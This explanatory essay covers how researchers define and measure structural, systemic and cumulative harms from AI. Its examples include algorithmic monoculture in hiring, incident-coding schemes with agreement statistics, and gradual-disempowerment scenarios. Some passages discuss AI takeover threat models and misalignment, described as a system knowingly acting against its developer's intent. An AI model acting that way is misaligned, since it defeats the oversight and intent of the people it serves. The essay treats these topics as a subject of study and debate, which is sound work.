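# Measuring structural and systemic harm from AI: contested concepts and their indicators

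## What are structural and systemic harms, and what does measuring them involve?

Structural and systemic harms from artificial intelligence (AI) come from the incentives that organisations face, from many organisations adopting the same technology, or from the connections between institutions. A single faulty program or ill-meaning user is not enough to explain them. Researchers have applied these terms to harms as varied as job losses, the spread of false information and the concentration of political power, and the European Union has written the term "systemic risk" into law. Critics object that the terms are too vague or metaphorical for anyone to measure what they describe. This objection is partly about the words themselves and partly about the difficulty of turning any broad idea into a number.

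### One vendor, many employers

Pymetrics built software that screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored new applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

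Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so employers had an ordinary reason to let software do the initial screening. But 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would also be rejected at any other company that used it. Separate models also had much in common, because 12 of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software advised rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would produce.

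Harm is damage that has occurred, and risk is the possibility of harm, described by its likelihood and severity. An applicant rejected by ten employers on the software's advice has suffered a harm, if losing the chance of an interview counts as damage, while someone about to send a first application faces a risk. The 4 per cent figure describes the past, so using it to estimate risk requires a further assumption, such as that employers will go on buying similar models and using them in the same way.

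Writing on AI has long sorted risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out structural risk, which arises from incentives and relations among actors even when nobody is malicious or incompetent. They distinguish the types by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented the accident, and a would-be attacker without access to the technology cannot misuse it. Changing one agent's behavior would leave a structural risk roughly the same.

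The hiring case only partly meets this test. If one of the 156 employers had stopped using the software, its own applicants would have been assessed differently, but the pattern across the other 155 would have stayed the same, so the problem looks structural from the employers' side. However, a change to the vendor's models could have altered results at every client, which makes the problem look much more like a design fault that one company could fix.

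Systemic risk is risk to how a whole system works, rather than to one part of it, though EU law defines the term more narrowly. A labour market that stops matching people with jobs is a systemic harm, while a poor hire harms one employer. The 4 per cent of a small group of persistent applicants does not by itself show systemic harm. Cumulative harm builds up from many effects that may each be minor. For example, repeated job rejections may add up to long unemployment. The best-known hypothesis of cumulative harm from AI is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

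These labels can overlap, because "structural" describes where a harm comes from, "systemic" describes what it damages, and "cumulative" describes how it grows. An accident can also be systemic if it happens in a model that a whole industry depends on.

### From concept to score

Political scientists faced the measurement problem earlier, with concepts such as democracy. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) separated four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the one explicit definition that a researcher chooses from that range. Indicators are observable quantities that serve as evidence about a concept nobody can observe directly, and scores are the values they give for particular cases. Operationalisation is the step from the systematised concept to a procedure that produces scores. Researchers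 also work in the other direction, since a strange score may lead them to revise the indicator or notice that the definition left something out.

In hiring, the background concept is something like exclusion by algorithm, which could mean that an applicant fails everywhere, that a racial group does worse than others, that no human ever reads the application, or that a person ends up without work. Bommasani and colleagues examined several of these meanings. One systematised concept, which they call systemic rejection, is that an applicant is rejected from every position he or she applied to. The indicator is the share of applicants with a given number of applications who received "do not recommend" from the software every time. The model gave each application a number between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as "do not recommend". The score for people with ten applications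 is 4 per cent.

Each step involved a debatable choice. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, reasoning that no employer can read thousands of applications by hand. Yet clients used the software's output in different ways, and some received it in five tiers instead of two. If some hiring managers did consider applicants the software had not recommended, the figure overstates how many people the employers rejected. "Everywhere" also refers only to one vendor's records. The average applicant sent only 1.24 applications through pymetrics, and some of those its models did not recommend may have found work with employers outside the data.

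Adverse impact, a different systematised concept measured with the same records, shows how much a finding can depend on operationalisation, in this case on the unit of analysis. US regulators suspect adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of those from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of those from white applicants, a ratio of about 0.9, which is above the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers applied the same rule to each position separately, in line with the US guidelines, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data to test.

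The sharpest disagreement about the case is over what to count as the harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that being screened out matters much in itself, and look instead at who ends up without a job. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. In their example, two firms hire one candidate each, in turn, from a pool of three. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate misses out only when ranked last, which happens in 2 of the 6 possible orders, or one in three. If each firm has its own ranking, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

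Their argument has limits that they partly concede. An interview can give practice and confidence even when no job follows, and firms that all chase the same candidates may fail to fill their posts. They also study hiring done entirely by algorithms, whereas pymetrics only screened applicants. Still, both sides could be right about the facts, because four per cent of persistent applicants may be rejected everywhere while total unemployment stays the same. The two sides disagree about which systematised concept should be called exclusion, and more records from pymetrics would not settle that.

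Looking back on the 2001 article, Adcock advises researchers to justify such choices by the purpose of the research instead of treating them as true or false. Someone studying access to human judgement then has reason to count screening decisions, and someone studying unemployment has reason to count jobs. But a definition too far from anything people mean by "exclusion" would mislead readers. Adcock also accepts that the framework does not apply to interpretive research, which studies how people understand their own situation and does not generally claim to measure anything. A study of what repeated rejection means to applicants would need other standards.

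Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the intended concept. Here, it is how well they support reading the 4 per cent figure as a measure of applicants being rejected wherever they apply. A critic who says that "do not recommend" is not really a rejection is challenging validity, while one who says that only joblessness matters is challenging the choice of concept. Improving the indicator cannot answer the second objection.

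Much work on AI does not make this distinction. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes systematisation as the step that evaluations of generative AI most often skip. Writing an explicit definition is slow, and evaluators are tempted to define a concept by whatever is easy to count, or to let paid annotators apply their own understanding of it. Some careful definitions still leave the scope unclear, while others fix it so rigidly that they exclude cases that belong and include others that do not.

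### Four complaints that people run together

Someone who calls structural harm or systemic risk unmeasurable may mean that the concept is contested, that its boundaries are vague, that it rests on a metaphor, or that it does not specify the causes. Each complaint calls for a different response.

The idea of a contested concept goes back to the philosopher W. B. Gallie. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) discussed words such as "art" and "democracy", whose proper use people dispute endlessly and with respectable reasons. He imagined a sport like skittles with no points or judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call it the champion because they think it plays the game best. People disagree about democracy in a similar way. Some take it to mean above all the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others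 equal access to political office, and others the steady participation of citizens.

Gallie listed five conditions that define a contested concept. The word must credit some valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as the achievement must be open to change in ways that nobody can predict. Each party must know that others dispute its use of the word, and have some grasp of the criteria those others use. Gallie added two conditions to separate a contested concept from a confused one, in which people use a single word for two different things. All parties must trace their use back to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

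Gallie's examples are terms of praise, but later commentators have extended his account to negative terms, which would include words for harm. Exclusion in hiring fits the account fairly well, since people can reasonably disagree about how to rank a fair hearing, equal treatment of groups and an actual job. "Systemic risk" fits less well. In finance it usually means the collapse of an entire financial system through interconnected failures, whereas *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) follows EU law and uses it for large-scale threats to society. It is hard to name an exemplar that people who use either definition would all accept. Some of the disagreement over the term may therefore be confusion that separate definitions would resolve.

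When a concept is genuinely contested, defining it will not settle the dispute, because the people who lose out under the definition have reasons to reject it. Researchers can still measure harm by stating which systematised concept they are using, or by measuring several rival concepts and checking whether the results support the same conclusion. The scores will not establish that the preferred concept is the right one.

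Vagueness at the boundaries is easier to deal with. Bommasani and colleagues define algorithmic monoculture as the state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, but neither "many" nor "similar" has a precise threshold. Two researchers who agree on the clear cases may still classify borderline ones differently and get different totals. Researchers can fix this by setting a cut-off, as US regulators did with their four-fifths rule, or by replacing a yes-or-no category with a scale, such as the share of employers who use one vendor. Any cut-off will be partly arbitrary, so a careful study also checks whether its finding holds under other cut-offs. Gallie used "vague" for a harder problem, which is that the proper use of a contested concept today is no sure guide to its proper use in new circumstances. A cut-off that suits hiring software in 2022 may need a new justification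 once the software does something else.

"Monoculture" is also a metaphor, borrowed from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche and suggest asking what made the slope so steep, rather than what set the snow moving. Such metaphors can point researchers towards a mechanism, but they cannot measure the steepness of a slope made of incentives until they specify which observable quantity it represents. Hedden and Raghavan warn against condemning shared algorithms because of the farming analogy. Their own argument suggests that the analogy fails because disease shrinks the harvest, whereas a shared ranking of candidates, on their assumptions, does not change the number of jobs filled. Defining a term literally does not justify conclusions that rested on the metaphor, which still need their own arguments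 or evidence.

The last complaint is that a term names a bad outcome and hints at a source without saying how the source leads to the outcome. This may be the most serious complaint for measurement, because the indicator can then rise for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose everyone accepts that 4 per cent of persistent applicants fail everywhere they apply. They may fail because employers share a model, because different models rely on the same game results, or because some people apply only for jobs that do not suit them. Bommasani and colleagues could investigate the last possibility because software, unlike a human recruiter, can be rerun on the same applicant. They ran every applicant through every model and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one model, so where people applied affected whether they failed everywhere.

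A researcher can use a definition to specify the causal path they have in mind, which determines the comparison they have to make. They need that comparison to find out whether the cause is at work, because the definition can't establish it.

### What depends on the definitions

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, and those companies need to know what to look for. Uuk and colleagues searched the academic literature using twenty terms, including "structural risk", "existential risk" and "societal impact", and selected 86 of the 1,781 documents they found. From these they identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. The categories include environmental damage, discrimination, warfare, loss of control over AI and harm to animals. The researchers recorded what scholars have written without judging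 how plausible the risks are, so their list is best read as a description of the background concept. No single indicator could cover that concept, and a narrower legal definition is easier to apply because it leaves out some of these harms.

The choice of term also affects where research effort goes. People who see a problem as an accident tend to ask for more reliable and interpretable systems, and those who see it as misuse ask for limits on access. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who took the structural view, concluded that social scientists and historians should join the engineers. They also called for more thought about shared norms and institutions, because no company or country can remove a structural risk alone. That conclusion depends on the claim that changing one agent would make little difference. If nobody has checked that claim, as with the vendor in the hiring case, calling a harm "structural"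 is weak support for collective rules.

Companies can leave a measure unused because the concept behind it is undefined. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to test systems built on large language models. The interviews covered representational harm, which occurs when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. Seven of the 12 had felt unable to use published measures because the underlying concept lacked a clear definition or any link to existing theory. One described getting a number but having no way to tell what level would be a problem. The group was small and few of the people invited took part, so the interviews identify possible problems but can't establish how common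 they are. Some participants also gave low priority to measuring any harm that they did not know how to reduce. Structural harms would often get low priority for that reason, since a single company can seldom fix them alone.

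## Is structural risk a category of risk or a way of looking at risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structure as a perspective and wanted analysts to use it alongside the accident and misuse perspectives. Many later writers treat structural risk as a third type of risk. The choice matters for measurement because researchers can count the risks in a category, but they can apply a perspective to any risk, so it doesn't define a separate set to count.

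### Two directions of influence

Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives in which people act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how AI changes that environment and how the environment changes decisions about AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state process surveillance data well enough to find an opponent's hidden missiles and submarines. An opponent that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would thus raise the risk of war without any AI system taking part in the fighting. They accept that nobody yet knows how plausible this scenario is. They see similar mechanisms in ordinary markets, where AI may favour large companies or make it cheaper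 to replace workers.

Their example of structure affecting AI is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

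Some later definitions leave out the environment's effect on the AI system. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defines structural risks as those caused by how a system shapes the broader environment, which covers the nuclear scenario but not the Uber crash, where the environment shaped the system. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists accident, misuse and structural risks as types that organisations have to manage.

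### The case against a category

Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) in collaboration with Jess Whittlestone. Clarke had noticed people using "structural risk" for different ideas and argued that it is first of all a perspective, which involves asking how incentives make a harm more likely. This question applies to any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Clarke suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter for a given risk, or how far changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

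The post still leaves room for treating structural risk as a category. Writers could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided they make this definition clear and accept its vague boundaries. Clarke also names some risks that need neither malice nor incompetence. For example, competent organisations might hand control to AI systems step by step to stay competitive, a scenario close to gradual disempowerment.

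One reader objected to the post's description of the Uber crash as partly an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke agreed that the crash was not simply an accident and expressed doubts about the whole scheme. Clarke now thought that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often all three. Sorting failures by which one is "mostly" responsible, on this view, adds a confusing abstraction, because it is unclear what "mostly" means. Clarke still treated incentives as a cause worth examining, so the reply casts doubt on the label more than on the original argument.

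The machine-learning researcher David Krueger recommended Clarke's post as an introduction, but wrote in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural. Read literally, this is a claim about what share of the risk is structural, the kind of claim Clarke had rejected. It makes more sense as a claim that bad incentives contribute to most of the ways AI might cause such a catastrophe, since negligence could contribute to most of them too.

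Krueger's main worry was that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" suggests more strongly than "accident" that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. A coder classifying cases who hears "structural" as an excuse may avoid the label whenever someone behaved badly, regardless of the incentives.

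Shah and Dafoe later co-authored Google DeepMind's main paper on its approach to safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It distinguishes four kinds of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches very skilled people across a wide range of tasks. These are misuse, misalignment (a system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, with no single agent at fault. Changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented them, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test, and neither would changing one system's alignment or safety controls.

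The paper then sets structural risks aside because they often need individual approaches, and new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily supply. Shah and colleagues also warn that their four areas can overlap and don't cover every risk, because they grouped risks by the kind of remedy each needs. This is a reasonable way to divide up work, but it was not designed for counting incidents. On their definition the Uber crash is not structural, since leaving the braking system on would have prevented it, yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose that crash to show why structure matters. The definition also combines two conditions that don't always occur together. If every company in a race were reckless, each would be at fault, but restraint by any one of them would change very little.

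### Kilian's three categories

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute did try to sort structural risks into categories, based on what comes first. In "antecedent structural causes", a norm or incentive precedes the danger from AI, as when the custom of sharing software openly leads developers to release a powerful model with undiscovered flaws. In "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society, as when recommendation algorithms push users towards more extreme content. The third category is harmful feedback loops, as when companies speed up development to beat competitors, governments invest more for national security, and each gives the other a reason to go faster.

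Incidents would be hard to assign to these categories consistently. Kilian illustrates structural causes with a company that rushes out an unsafe model under competitive pressure, then illustrates feedback loops with the same kind of race. He also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which would put all of them in the third category. Which event comes first also depends on where the analyst starts. Recommendation algorithms may have changed society, but companies built them because attention brings in advertising revenue. Kilian calls the classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem" and concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective. He cites Clarke and Krueger for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, but Clarke's post does not make that claim.

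### Coding five incidents

A small example shows how much the "structural share" depends on the coding scheme. Of its five incidents, only the Uber crash is real.

- **Uber crash.** Engineers turn off an emergency brake under pressure to impress.
- **Voice fraud.** A criminal clones a director's voice to steal money, using a tool whose maker dropped identity checks because its rivals had none.
- **Hospital delay.** Scheduling software misreads a date format and patients miss treatment. Nobody was under unusual pressure.
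- **Flood reports.** Three news sites publish unchecked AI-written stories because each would lose readers by being slower than the others. Readers get false information about a flood.
- **Deleted files.** A former employee uses a coding assistant to write a program that wipes a company's records.

| Incident | Malice | Error | Incentives | Cause closest to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | | ✓ | ✓ | Error |
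| Voice fraud | ✓ | | ✓ | Malice |
| Hospital delay | | ✓ | | Error |
| Flood reports | | | ✓ | Incentives |
| Deleted files | ✓ | | | Malice |

The structural share of the same five incidents depends on how they are coded. An exclusive scheme allows one cause per incident. If coders choose the cause closest to the harm, one incident (20 per cent) is structural. If they choose incentives whenever incentives played a part, the figure is 60 per cent. If coders can record several causes per incident, incentives still appear in 60 per cent of incidents, but malice and error each appear in 40 per cent, so the figures add up to 140 per cent. Dividing by the seven ticks in the table gives shares that add up to 100 per cent, and incentives then make up 43 per cent of all causes.

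Real coding guides contain rules like these. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which covers 253 incidents involving AI agents, labellers had to choose the cause closest to the agent's decision when two causes fitted. That rule suits engineers who want to fix agents, but it tends to leave out remote causes such as market pressure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, hosts a scheme that covers only technical causes of failure. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that this is in tension with the database's inclusion of harms to society that involve no technical failure. Such a scheme would exclude the flood reports, and its structural share would be zero whatever had happened.

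The structural share also depends on how thoroughly someone investigates. A coder who read only the first commentary on the Uber crash would have recorded a technical error and no incentive, which would have lowered the figure in the several-causes scheme from 60 to 40 per cent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases often lack the information needed to identify causes precisely. If the structural share rose over several years, either better investigations or worse incentives might explain the rise.

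### Would two coders agree?

Researchers usually check a coding scheme by having two people apply it separately. Simple percentage agreement is misleading because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

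Suppose one coder labels the five incidents by the closest cause and another chooses incentives whenever they played a part. They agree on the hospital, the flood reports and the deleted files, so pₒ is 0.6. The first coder uses "error" for 40 per cent of cases, "malice" for 40 per cent and "incentives" for 20 per cent. The second uses them for 20, 20 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two proportions for each label and adding the results gives pₑ = 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.28. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.44, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Five cases are far too few for a real test, but these coders agree about every fact and differ only in how they choose between causes. A written rule for choosing would raise kappa to 1 without showing that either 20 or 60 per cent was the right share for "incentives".

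Published kappa scores, which measure labelling agreement, are highest where the causes are narrow and technical. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts failures in the systems that run AI models into four groups, including infrastructure and configuration failures. When 31 incidents were labelled again, kappa was 0.89, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00, but on only 20 incidents and with an annotator who had written related work.

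Labellers tend to agree less on broader questions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children. Its coders independently labelled 150 of them, and their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, two automated labellers used the same guide but disagreed on at least one point in 134 of 252 incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers 487 incidents, flags debatable judgements about an agent's causal role but gives no agreement statistics.

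Overlapping categories account for some disagreement. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort risks from the research literature into seven categories, and it matched the existing human coding 83 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches were not clearly mistakes. For instance, the model classified the risk of an ideal system used for an unintended purpose as misuse, while the human coders had classified it as a safety failure.

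Coders who can apply several labels don't have to choose just one, but researchers then need another way to score agreement. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that coders share by the number that any of them used. If one coder labels the Uber crash "error" and "incentives" and another labels it only "error", the index is one half. The index averaged 0.71 for three coders who labelled five AI security incidents. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance agreement.

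We can infer little from this about how well coders would agree on incentives, which short incident reports rarely contain evidence of. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduce variation between annotators but don't remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

If Krueger is right and incentives contribute to nearly everything, labelling incidents by whether an incentive contributed does little to distinguish one from another. Another difficulty is that coders can agree on most incidents and still have a low kappa. Two coders might each find an incentive in 95 of 100 incidents and agree on 92 of the 100, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 90, so kappa would be only 0.16. *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021) reports this effect in a study of software documents, where some labels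 had over 90 per cent agreement and a very low kappa.

### Measuring an incentive instead

Defenders of the perspective can reply that it was never meant to produce a share and can still guide measurement. A researcher could choose one risk and one incentive, then estimate how much the risk would fall if the incentive were weaker. This is close to the question Clarke proposed, and it does not require deciding whether the risk is structural.

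Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's test cars have eight serious incidents per million miles when the engineers are both poorly trained and under pressure to impress. Relieving the pressure would reduce this to two, and so would better training, so each change on its own would prevent 75 per cent of the incidents. These figures add up to 150 per cent because many incidents happen only when both causes are present, and those incidents are counted twice. So even for a single risk, there may be no single correct figure for how much of it is structural. The effect of relieving the pressure is still well defined, and the company can compare it with the effect and cost of training.

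To estimate that effect, researchers might check whether engineers turn off safety features more often before an important demonstration than at other times, allowing for the extra testing that demonstrations involve. They would need records of decisions as well as of harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. If so, counting completed safety reviews would miss the problem, but recording how often managers overrule a review as a launch approaches might reveal it.

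The method works less well for competition between organisations, where a structural account is most distinctive. If one company slows down, its rivals may take its customers and the total risk may hardly change. A study of that company alone would then overstate the benefit of relieving the pressure. Researchers would have to compare whole industries or countries, for instance before and after a rule that binds every company, and there are far fewer of these than there are companies. Nuclear war offers no outcomes to count, so a study would have to rely on something earlier in the causal chain, such as how safe officials believe their own missiles are.

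Kilian proposes an index for these larger settings that would combine scores for the spread of AI, its integration into business and defence, the state of AI policy, and people's dependence on AI. He says such measures would track structural forces without quantifying any particular risk. But two countries could adopt AI equally fast under very different competitive pressure and still score alike on much of the index. Kilian also suggests simulations in which companies and states follow set rules, so that researchers can vary the incentives and observe the results. Those results would depend on the rules, and choosing realistic ones takes evidence about how real engineers and officials respond to pressure.

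## Do scenarios of slow decline rest on metaphor or mechanism?

Scenarios of slow decline are one possible source of rules for simulations like Kilian's. In these scenarios, many small changes cause people to lose control of society, or society to lose its ability to recover from shocks, without AI suddenly seizing power. Writers also describe these scenarios with images, such as a frog in slowly heating water. To measure anything, researchers have to know what remains of the argument without these images.

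### Two accounts of decline

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins with the claim that large systems such as economies and states serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

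If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Problems in one system then spread to others, as when rich companies use their money to shape regulation. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

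Nearly all of this argument is literal. Its main variable is how far a system depends on human participation, and its main causal claim is that this dependence affects how well the system serves people. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the extreme end of the process to "cattle in an industrial farm", but the argument doesn't depend on that comparison. The evidence for it is weak because nobody has seen a modern society that could run without people. The nearest cases are rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues discuss these states and propose some metrics of human influence.

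The "accumulative" hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different path, in which many smaller disruptions from AI weaken society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

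The variables here are the disruptions, the connections between systems, and resilience. Resilience has a literal meaning that researchers could measure, for example as the time a payment system takes to recover from a failure. But Kasirzadeh leaves setting critical thresholds to other work and describes the time axis of the paper's main diagram as purely illustrative.

The boiling frog metaphor implies that nobody reacts because each step is too small to notice. The hypothesis does not include that claim, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, so the metaphor is a poor summary of it.

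The two accounts also predict different observations. Under the first, the economy could grow and public services could run smoothly while people lost influence over both. Under the second, the systems themselves become fragile. An index of "slow decline" that averaged indicators of the two could stay level even as one of them came true.

### Does anyone fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers rely "exclusively" on positive feedback, which reinforces a change. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. Jedlička thinks people would supply plenty of it, as they did when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and when Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. He expects AI to lead to different outcomes in the United States, Europe and China, and to possibly violent conflict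 between those who depend on AI for their living and those who have lost work to it.

He also thinks the scenarios neglect how people interpret events. People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions can change it. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, people's response to AI will depend on whom they blame for layoffs, whether or not AI caused them.

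Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both consider forces that could counter decline, so "exclusively" is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows decline as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh also asks how to tell when negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process, which assumes that it has done so until then. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and whether one system could check another, as when a government regulates companies. They expect AI to weaken these checks, for instance because a state with automated security forces has less to fear from a crowd.

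A narrower version of the criticism is more convincing. In both scenarios, resistance tends to fail or make matters worse. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend countermeasures, but neither paper explains in any detail how a strike or a popular movement might reverse the trend.

The disagreement is then about whether AI gives people reasons to resist faster than it takes away their power to do so. Historical cases are of limited help in settling this. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, while Kulveit and colleagues can reply that earlier employers still needed workers of some kind. A more direct test would compare strikes in occupations where AI can do most of the work with strikes in occupations where it can do little. If workers in the first group kept winning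 concessions as often as those in the second, that would be evidence against the claim that people lose their influence when a system stops needing their labour.

Jedlička's alternative is hard to test too. He accepts that he has not specified when each mechanism becomes decisive, and he allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, so decades of falling human influence would be compatible with his view. His point about interpretation creates a further difficulty. If a published indicator showed people losing influence, and alarmed voters responded by passing laws that stopped the decline, a forecast of continued decline would fail even though its causal reasoning was right. Researchers can allow for this by forecasting what will happen if no new countermeasures appear, and by recording those that do.

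### One name, several scenarios

People who worry about gradual disempowerment do not all worry about the same thing. *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, an online discussion, opens with a contributor's complaint that writers often use the phrase for any scenario in which people slowly lose power, while many readers take it to mean the specific argument of Kulveit and colleagues. The contributor suggested "tabooing" the term, which means explaining the idea without using it, and proposed "disempowerment which is gradual" for the broader meaning.

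Others doubted that this would help. One expected most people to take the phrase literally, whatever its inventors intended. Another pointed out that there is always more to clarify, since a reader might think "gradual" means more than ten years when the writer meant five. The first contributor replied that the risk was unusually large here, because people who share a label may overestimate how much support an idea has.

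A few forum comments can't establish how common this confusion is, but other discussions show real disagreement. A comment on *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* says the biggest clash is over the claim that things might go badly even if researchers "solve alignment", meaning they make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader asked for more concrete examples, and one of the paper's authors agreed that it had not fully explained how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover. The paper introduces gradual disempowerment as a contrast to abrupt takeover, but this author was interested in it partly because it might make a takeover more likely.

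These views need different indicators. Someone who sees gradual disempowerment as a route to takeover would look for AI systems gaining access to weapons, money or critical infrastructure. Someone who thinks disempowerment could happen even with perfectly obedient AI would look at how much governments and companies still need people. Both would count as agreeing in a survey of whether experts were "concerned about gradual disempowerment".

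### An older dispute about violence

Peace researchers had a similar argument half a century ago. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence as the cause of the gap between what people could achieve, physically and mentally, and what they do achieve. If no identifiable person is responsible, the violence is structural. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today would be violence because medicine can prevent it, whereas the same death in the eighteenth century was not, because nobody knew how to prevent it.

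The economist Kenneth Boulding replied in *Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung* (1977) that structural violence is a metaphor likening poverty to a thug who beats and robs a victim. He argued that the processes that keep people poor are quite different from those that lead to fighting, and that the metaphor distracted researchers from social structures that do lead to fighting.

Galtung defined violence broadly because, if it means only deliberate injury, a society can count as peaceful while many of its members die of avoidable hunger. This is a reason to give those deaths the same moral weight as war deaths, but Boulding could agree and still deny that the two have the same causes.

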